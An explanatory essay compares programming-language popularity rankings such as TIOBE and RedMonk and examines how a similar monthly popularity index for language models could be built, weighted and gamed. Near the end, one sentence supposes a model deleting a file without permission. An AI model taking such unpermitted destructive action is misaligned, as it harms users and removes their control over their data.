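Other popularity rankings use different evidence and often differ from TIOBE. In September 2019, Julia was 36th on TIOBE, 33rd on RedMonk, 22nd on PYPL and 8th in a ranking by GitHub stars and copies that covered only languages developed on GitHub.

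PYPL, the PopularitY of Programming Language index, counts how often people search Google for a tutorial on each language. It measures interest among readers, whereas TIOBE measures how much people have written. Old pages don't affect PYPL, so it should respond faster when interest changes. Cantu thinks searches are a truer sign of popularity than page counts, but he notes that mostly beginners and students search for tutorials. This may be why Python, a common first language, does even better on PYPL. In April 2026, it led the second-placed language by more than 23 percentage points on PYPL and by nearly 10 on TIOBE, according to Statistics Times' *Top Computer Languages* (2026).

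RedMonk, a firm that studies the software industry, tries to get closer to what programmers do. It has published a ranking about twice a year since 2012, and combines two counts. One is the number of pull requests in public projects on GitHub. The other is the number of questions about each language on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask one another for help. The table compares TIOBE's ranking for November 2026 with RedMonk's for January 2026:

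| Language | TIOBE | RedMonk |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| Java | 3 | 3 |
| C++ | 4 | 7 (tied) |
| C# | 5 | 4 (tied) |
| JavaScript | 6 | 1 |
| R | 7 | 13 |
| Go | 10 | 12 |

The largest difference is for C, which is eight places lower on RedMonk, while JavaScript is five places higher. JavaScript runs on nearly every website, and web developers share a lot of code in public. C is common in operating systems and in the software inside machines, much of which companies probably keep private. Which language is more popular therefore depends partly on whether one counts pages or public code. Perl isn't in RedMonk's top 20 at all, which is another reason to doubt that its rise on TIOBE reflected a surge in use. (RedMonk's counts go back many years, though, so a recent surge might not show up yet.)

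RedMonk (2026) doesn't claim that its programming language ranking represents general use, and warns that adjacent places often can't be distinguished. It advises readers to look at the group a language falls into rather than its exact rank.

### A ranking loses its data

The number of questions on Stack Overflow peaked in 2016 and then declined, slowly at first and much faster after ChatGPT became widely available. By mid-2025, it was about a tenth of the peak, according to RedMonk's *Stack Overflow and the Programming Language Rankings*. Programmers who would once have posted a question in public now ask an AI assistant in private, or let the assistant write the code, so the question never comes up. The ranking by the magazine IEEE Spectrum has the same problem. Between 2024 and 2025, weekly questions about the languages it covers fell by 78% on Stack Exchange, the network that includes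 Stack Overflow, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Mean Bring an End to Top Programming Language Rankings?*

The decline in new questions makes RedMonk's ranking slower to change, not more volatile, because RedMonk counts all questions ever asked. Suppose an old language has 500,000 questions and a new one has 20,000, but the new one gains 40,000 more a year than the old one. The new language will catch up in 12 years. If the flow of questions falls to a tenth, catching up will take 120 years, even if programmers switch to the new language just as fast.

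Zig, a fairly new language, seems to have this problem already. It ranks 58th on GitHub but 83rd on Stack Overflow, and 82nd overall. RedMonk suspects other growing languages are disadvantaged in the same way. In 2025 it called half of its data "increasingly stale", but knew of no public data that could replace it.

The GitHub half of RedMonk's data then became doubtful too. When RedMonk compiled its January 2026 ranking, it found surprisingly few pull requests for the second half of 2025, even though AI assistants were helping people write code faster than ever. It published the ranking about three months late and offered two possible explanations for the low count. The GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on the site, might be missing data, or programmers might be putting a smaller share of their code in public projects.

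There is some support for both. GitHub (2025) announced that from 7 October it would remove many details of pull requests from its public feed of events, which is where the archive gets its data. If those details included the ones RedMonk uses, pull requests could have disappeared from its count even though programmers were still making them. RedMonk doesn't mention this change, so the connection is only a possibility. As for private code, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that only about 18.5% of activity on the site is in public projects, so a fairly small shift from public to private work could remove a large part of what RedMonk can see.

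TIOBE has not had such an obvious collapse, but people have begun to ask Jansen why he doesn't use a language model instead of search engines. He answered in March 2026 that the index measures how much material about each programming language exists on the public internet, and that search engines are the most direct way to estimate this. Language models are trained on the same pages, so using one would give the same information less precisely.

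This is a good argument against asking a model for the ranking. A model would have to guess at numbers that a search engine at least tries to count, and its answer might change with the wording of the question. But the argument doesn't address the problem RedMonk ran into, that programmers may no longer leave public traces of what they use. TIOBE would notice this later than RedMonk did, if at all, because a tutorial from 2015 can still count as a hit today. One of the most requested changes to the index is to count only pages from the past year. That would make it more current but also expose it to the same decline in public writing.

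## A TIOBE-style index for language models

Some people would like language models to have a public, monthly popularity index like TIOBE's. The best version would measure which models people keep choosing after trying the alternatives. Web pages are poor evidence of this, but several companies now publish figures that measure it more closely.

The idea has no single author. Tabbit (2026), whose app offers more than 20 models, makes perhaps the clearest case for it in the post that introduced its own weekly ranking. PulseAugur's *AgentTape index ranks AI models by usage, not just benchmarks* reports that the Reddit user Celestialien posted a related index, AgentTape, which blends usage with benchmark performance, cost and speed. Such a blend can't separate popularity from capability, because a strong model that few people use can get the same score as a weaker one that many people use.

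### The case for counting choices

The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* points out that people often ask a language model to rewrite an email or summarise an article, but most benchmarks consist of exam questions and coding puzzles. Benchmark designers decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. In a usage ranking, both depend on what people use the models for.

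Anuma's *The Qwen Surge* (2026) argues that neither a laboratory test nor a blind vote shows what a person chooses when they have a real task and can pick freely among dozens of models. Anuma and Tabbit both sell apps that offer this choice, so they have an interest in the argument. Mammouth had made a more personal version of it in 2024, saying that as people hand over bigger decisions, picking a model becomes more like picking an adviser, and taste starts to matter as well as correct answers.

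Repeated choices are better evidence than first ones. People may try a model because it is in the news, but someone who still uses it three months later, after trying two others, has compared them on real work. Such comparisons seem to be common, at least in apps that make them easy. Mammouth's *Get the best result from your prompt* reports that 34% of text prompts went to more than one model and 12% went to at least three.

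A simple count of prompts loses this information. If the manager of the property-management office sends a question to model A, dislikes the answer and sends it to model B, each model gets one prompt. A better index would credit the model she continues with. Anuma's *Consumer AI Model Rankings* (2026) comes close to this by recording when people switch models between consecutive messages. Over 90 days, it tracked 4,471 switches by 1,258 users. GPT-5.4 was the most chosen model, with 21.6% of picks in the latest 30 days, but over the 90 days it lost 51 more users to other models than it gained, which a ranking by picks alone would not show.

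Switch counts can also be misleading. People switched 117 times from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93 times in the other direction, so many of them were probably using both models rather than abandoning one.

Tabbit correctly describes its ranking as "impossible to game by training for a fixed test" and warns readers not to treat popularity as a verdict on capability. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, joined the app on 14 August, reached fifth place after three days of counted use and was first the following week. Despite its earlier warning, Tabbit's *GLM-5.3 Takes the Top Spot* (2026) called this a clear signal that users had recognised the jump in capability. Users may have done so, since Zhipu had published better benchmark scores for the model, but they may also have wanted to try something new. A ranking can't distinguish the two until the novelty has worn off.

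### Mammouth and the Enter key

The index in Mammouth's *Introducing the LLM Popularity index* (2024) was an early attempt at what TIOBE-style proposals have in mind, with a percentage for each model. Pressing the Enter key sent a prompt to Llama 3, and the results show how much this mattered:

| Model | Share of prompts, June 2024 | Share if Llama 3 is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | about 45% | |
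| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 49% |
| Claude | 14% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 4.7% | 8% |

(Llama 3's share is approximate because Mammouth gives it as both 45% and 47%, while the other four shares leave 44.1%.)

Mammouth acknowledged that it had probably overestimated Llama 3's popularity. Its staff had made Llama 3 the default because it was their own favourite, though they thought its speed made it a serious contender anyway. We can't tell from the data whether they were right. Leaving Llama 3 out, as in the last column, doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who pressed Enter might have split differently between the other four models if the key hadn't selected Llama 3.

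The company said it was considering a different default for its next study. On its page, it refers readers to editions from September 2024 onwards but does not say whether it made the change.

The monthly figures also hid how sharply Claude's share of requests rose after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. Mammouth's *Claude's popularity surpasses GPT's following the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the share was 9.3% in the ten days before the release and 19.4% in the ten days after it. The figure for June, 14%, is roughly the average of the two. The monthly index therefore showed GPT-4o with nearly twice Claude's share, even though Claude had just overtaken it.

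The index wasn't independent of other rankings, either. Mammouth says it selects the models it offers partly by consulting Arena and the benchmark LiveBench, so a model that did badly on those might never have been offered.

### What counts as one model

TIOBE can list Python as a single entry because people agree on what Python is. Language models are harder to separate. In October 2024, Anthropic released a major update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Programmers started calling it 3.6, and Willison says this is why the next version was 3.7. A count by name would have combined two quite different models.

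The opposite problem occurs when one model has several names. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy*, the company offers each series under a general name such as qwen-max, a name with a date, and a name ending in "latest". The maintainers of an index have to work out which of these names refer to the same model on a given day, and this can change when a new version comes out.

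Grouping versions of a model can reverse the order of a ranking. OpenRouter publishes the number of requests by length, and in its 10,000-token band for the week beginning 2 November, GPT-6 Luna had 311 million. Four versions of DeepSeek's Flash model each had fewer (252, 213, 210 and 199 million), but their total of 874 million was nearly three times Luna's. Listing products separately can also make a company look more prominent, because it can hold several places at once. The Chinese company Meitu, for example, had five apps on a list of 50 mobile AI apps by the investment firm a16z.

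A model's settings can also greatly change its score and cost. OpenRouter's ranking doesn't list them separately, and few other sources of usage data are likely to record them.

The most practical unit to rank is probably the model family, such as Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek Flash, with a breakdown by version and a separate total for each company. The office would use the version figures to choose a model and the company totals to decide whose customer service to rely on.

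### Signals and shares

The closest working model for such an index is probably DB-Engines, a monthly ranking of database systems. Many databases, like many language models, are commercial products. The ranking's signals include search-engine results for a system's name together with the word "database", general interest in the system, job advertisements, Stack Overflow questions and LinkedIn profiles.

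An index of language models could count web mentions, tokens and paying companies. It could also include spending and the number of developers, which Vantage's *Model index* (2026) already reports for 47 families of models. For open-weight models, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a site that compares downloads from Hugging Face with use on OpenRouter. Langfuse, whose software helps companies monitor their AI applications, could contribute figures on what developers build with. Krauth (2025), in *State of LLMs on the Application Layer*, used Langfuse's records to study the choices of more than 20,000 organisations.

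All of these signals have gaps. Ramp's count of paying businesses misses people whose employers don't provide the AI they use at work, as Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out. Token counts can penalise a model for being concise. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-5.5 through its Intelligence Index, the model scored higher than its predecessor and wrote about 40% fewer tokens. If the same happened in customers' work, the new model would have to do about two-thirds more jobs to write as many tokens as the old one.

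Like TIOBE, the publisher would have to put its counts on one scale before combining them. DB-Engines divides each count by the average for the top five systems in the same category, so the scores would stay the same if LinkedIn doubled its membership and every system's count doubled with it.

TIOBE's method of dividing by the total has the same advantage and gives percentages, which are easier to read. But every new entrant lowers the others' shares a little. These small drops could add up for language models, since Interconnects' site alone covers 792 models from the last two years. Dividing by the average of the leaders avoids the problem unless a newcomer joins the leaders.

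Converting payment figures into shares takes an extra step, because a business can pay several companies. Ramp's August figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI add up to 87.2%. If these were the only three developers, dividing each figure by that sum would give shares of 49.9%, 45.5% and 4.6%. A reader could then wrongly conclude that half of Ramp's businesses pay Anthropic, but the figure was 43.5%.

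Downloads need an adjustment for age, since an older model has had longer to collect them. In *Time-decayed rankings for model popularity*, Solmaz (2026) divides a model's total downloads by its age. A Qwen model with 150 million downloads in one year then ranks above a Llama model with 200 million in two years, which averages 100 million a year. This improves on the raw total but still reacts slowly, because Llama's score would be the same if all its downloads had come in the first year. A monthly index could count only the month's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, instead compares a model's downloads with a baseline that allows for its age and size.

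### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose an index covers three families of models and uses three signals. The shares are invented, though the pattern resembles the real one, with a famous brand, a business favourite and a cheap model that handles a lot of automated work:

| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web mentions | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of tokens | 20% | 30% | 50% |
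| Share of paying firms | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| **Index with equal weights** | **43.3%** | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| **Index without mentions** | 30.0% | **37.5%** | 32.5% |
| **Index with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2** | 29.0% | 32.0% | **39.0%** |

With equal weights, A's score is (70 + 20 + 40)/3, or 43.3%, and A wins easily. If the publisher considers mentions too unreliable and averages the other two signals, B wins. A publisher that thinks tokens are the best evidence of real work might choose the weights in the last row, which put C first.

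A small change in the weights can change the leader. If tokens and paying firms are weighted equally, A comes first when mentions get more than about 13% of the total weight, and B comes first otherwise. No experiment could establish whether mentions should get 10% or 15%, because "popularity" has no precise meaning that would determine the weights.

IEEE Spectrum's *most popular languages* (2019) ranked programming languages by combining 11 measures from eight sources, and let readers change the weights. A similar tool would help the office, which might look only at paying firms. But journalists and advertisers would still mostly quote the standard version, so the publisher would have to defend the standard weights. It should at least set the weights before it sees each month's results, and recalculate past months when it changes them.

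### Entry rules, defaults and bundles

TIOBE's requirement of 5,000 Google hits keeps out languages that hardly anyone uses. A similar threshold for models could exclude the ones readers most want to know about. In late November 2026, when OpenRouter was processing around 250 trillion tokens a week, it listed Claude Fable 5.2 as new with 18.5 billion tokens and Muse Ember with 12.1 billion. Even a threshold of 0.1% of that traffic would have excluded both the strongest public model and the cheap one that the office is considering.

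OpenRouter uses a much lower threshold, a million tokens a week, for its list of fast-growing models, so that a model can't qualify by growing from almost nothing. An index could show every model it has data for and mark those that haven't yet been available for a full month. It would also need a rule for models from anonymous developers, such as Crouton Alpha, which was eighth on OpenRouter that week with 5.1 trillion tokens. Once the developer identified itself, the index could add those tokens to the right family, but only by revising a published ranking.

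After Mammouth's experience, leaving out default choices seems an obvious improvement. Each week, Tabbit counts the users who actively selected a model and completed at least one conversation with it, so a heavy user counts only once per model. Anuma also excludes agents and any messages that its software assigned to a model automatically.

Excluding defaults leaves most people out of the count. Only 24% of Anuma's users pick their own model. The other 76% may not care which model they use, or they may be happy with the one they get. Suppose 700 of an app's 1,000 users leave it on model A, while 60 deliberately choose A, 150 choose B and 90 choose C. A's share is 76% if the index counts everyone, but only 20% if it excludes defaults. Neither figure shows what the 700 would choose if they had to.

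An app's developer could test which of two models, A or B, people prefer by randomly choosing each new user's default. If 80% of those who started with A still used it a month later, but only 60% of those who started with B still used B, that would be good evidence that people prefer A. The developer would have to accept that some customers would start with a model it thought was worse or more expensive.

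Bundled products raise a similar problem. An office that pays for Google's email and documents also gets Gemini, even if nobody there wanted it. Counting the office as a Gemini customer would exaggerate Gemini's popularity, while leaving it out would ignore any staff who use Gemini every day. The index could require some sign of active use, such as a conversation on several different days, but Google would have to supply that information.

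### Showing the uncertainty

Unlike TIOBE, an index of models should publish margins of error. In Anuma's ranking, GPT-5.4 led Qwen-3.6-Max by 3.2 points, based on 8,980 picks. If each pick had come from a different person, the lead would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But regular users presumably made many picks each. If only 1,500 people had made all the picks and each person had stuck to one model, the margin would be about 3.2 points, as large as the lead.

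Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* counts the work that AI agents leave in public on GitHub. It labels each figure as exact or an estimate, and warns that some large estimates can change by 30 to 40% from one run to the next. It finds no usable trace of 12 of the 34 agents it follows, so it lists them separately and explains that absence from the ranking means "unmeasurable, not small". An index of models could do the same for open-weight models that companies run on their own computers.

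The choice of weights adds uncertainty that no margin of error includes. The publisher could calculate the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights and print each model's range of places, which would be more informative than naming only the winner. In the example above, A and C could each place anywhere from first to third, while B would always place first or second.

The number of weekends in a month can also affect a monthly index. CIOL's *ChatGPT leads GenAI usage as Claude, Perplexity and Gemini climb* cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that ChatGPT and Claude did better on weekdays in 2025, and Grok and DeepSeek at weekends. August 2026 had five full weekends and September had four, so DeepSeek's score would probably have fallen slightly in September even if it kept all its users. Using four complete weeks instead of a calendar month would fix this.

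### How models differ from programming languages

New models replace the leading ones too quickly for an index to build a record like TIOBE's. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of models' abilities, for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI reports that the next-longest lead lasted just over three months.

A company can also remove a popular model. In July 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* set 13 July as the date for withdrawing qwen-max, qwen-turbo and four others in its Beijing and Singapore regions. It recommended the newer Qwen3.6 series. But Anuma had just removed Qwen-3.6-Max, a model in that series, from its app and moved that model's users to Qwen-3.7-Plus. Qwen-3.6-Max had risen from about 4% of picks to 18% in a month, and its share fell to nearly zero within a week of the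 removal.

Anuma presents the episode as proof that consumers' preferences move in weeks. This may explain the rise, but Anuma caused the fall by removing the model from its app. Its ranking of 10 July still listed Qwen-3.6-Max second, because most of the 30 days it covered came before the removal. A reader could therefore have chosen a model from the list that the app no longer offered. This could not happen with Python in the TIOBE index, because nobody can withdraw the language from use.

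Most major programming languages also have no owner who profits from each use. A model's developer can cut its price, pay to promote it or make it the default in its own products. The companies that publish popularity rankings usually also sell access to models, so they may earn more from some than from others. This doesn't necessarily make a ranking dishonest, but a publisher that sold neither models nor access to them would be better. Even an independent publisher would hear from the companies it ranked. DB-Engines says several database vendors asked within days why their scores had changed.

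Names cause more trouble for language models than for programming languages. Claude is a common French first name and Gemini is a star sign, and adding the word "model" to the search would return pages about fashion models. ChatGPT, the most famous name, belongs to an app that has used many models. A blogger who writes "I asked ChatGPT" usually doesn't say which model answered, so an index can't credit the page to GPT-6.2 Sol or any other model. Model names are also brands that companies spend money to promote, so counting mentions would partly measure advertising budgets.

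These differences affect how useful the index would be, as well as how accurate. A popular programming language becomes more valuable because people write free code for it and teach it to others, and learning a new language can take months. Switching models is usually much quicker, and some of the benefits of one model's popularity extend to other models. For example, a guide to writing good prompts for Claude will mostly work for GPT too.

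### What it would cost to cheat

Web mentions would be the easiest signal to fake, because language models can write the pages. Suppose the web contains a million pages about the three families in the earlier example, and the index uses equal weights. B trails A by 11.7 points, but about 305,000 new pages about B would move it ahead. A's share of mentions would fall from 70% to about 54%, and B's would rise from 20% to 39%. Writing that many 1,000-token pages would cost about $150 at Muse Ember's price.

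The attacker would also have to pay for hosting and get search engines to index the pages, and the indexing would probably be the hard part. TIOBE's check for irrelevant results wouldn't remove the pages, because they would be about B. Taking the median of the three shares instead of the average wouldn't help much, because B would then need about 333,000 pages. Counting only sites with independent editors would be a better defence, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and the index would miss most of what ordinary users write.

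Faking tokens costs more. Tenth place on OpenRouter in that week in late November required 4.4 trillion tokens. At Ember's price for input tokens, a developer would pay OpenRouter about $440,000 to send that many to its own model, but it would get most of that money back as the model's seller. Its remaining costs would be OpenRouter's fee, about $24,000 at the 2025 rate of 5.5%, and the computing. A developer could also offer the model free and let other people generate the tokens.

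OpenRouter could limit this by capping the tokens it counts from any one customer. The cap would also exclude some genuine heavy use, and an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts. Only OpenRouter has the account records needed to enforce the cap, so readers would have to trust the company with another adjustment.

Counting paying firms is harder to exploit because each one has to be a real business, but a developer could still inflate the count with very cheap offers. One percentage point of Ramp's index is about 850 companies, so a developer could gain a point by persuading that many to take a $1 trial. The index could count only companies that had spent at least $50 a month for three months. That would exclude most trials, but also the property-management office, whose bill for email would be $32 at most, and new models would take three months to appear in the index.

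The obvious way to manipulate a ranking based on deliberate choices, such as Tabbit's, is to create fake users. The app could ignore accounts less than three months old or require a payment card. Either rule would leave out some real people, especially newcomers and those who only use free services, making the sample less representative of the general public.

Combining signals protects the index only if each one is hard to fake, because an attacker can choose the easiest, as B did in the example. A publisher with little money for checking might do better to drop web mentions, even though they are the part of TIOBE's method that needs no one's cooperation.

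### Which decisions it could help with

A well-made index could help the office judge how much support is available for a model. A model that thousands of other businesses pay for is likely to have more guides, more compatible software and more users who have already met the same problem. Ware (2025) argues in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the top models had become so close on benchmarks that the tools and services around them now set them apart. Comparing support is a reasonable way to choose between two models of similar ability, but it is much less persuasive when the gap is as large as the 29 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember on the Intelligence Index.

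The index could also help with hiring and training, since new staff are more likely to know a popular model. The benefit is probably small for office work, because someone who can use one chat app can usually learn another in a day. It is larger for a company whose programmers have built their work around one model developer's tools.

Such an index is perhaps most useful for judging staying power, as long as the reader looks at companies over a year or more and not at versions over a month. A popular version can still disappear, as Qwen-3.6-Max did when it was Anuma's second most popular model. DeepSeek jumped from outside the top 20 to third place in a week on Cloudflare's 2025 ranking of AI services, then settled in the top ten. Its rank after a few months was good evidence that the company had kept many of its new users. A steady number of paying firms would be even better evidence of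 staying power, because it suggests that the developer has the income to keep its service running.

The index would be a poor guide to peak ability. When Fable 5.2 first appeared on OpenRouter, it had about one three-thousandth as many tokens as the leader, and no choice of signals would have made it look like the strongest public model. Popularity also can't show that a model is safe. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 46% of organisations named security and safety as a reason for switching models, slightly more than named price or performance (quoted in Willison, 2024). But most customers can't test whether a model will delete a file without permission, so their choices mainly reflect what they have heard about it.

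The index also can't cover rare tasks, because it has too little data on them. If one in every thousand of Anuma's 8,980 picks concerned tenancy law in Wales, the ranking for that subject would rest on about nine picks, spread over as many as 37 models. A Welsh letting agent would learn more by giving two or three models a dozen old cases and having a solicitor read the answers.
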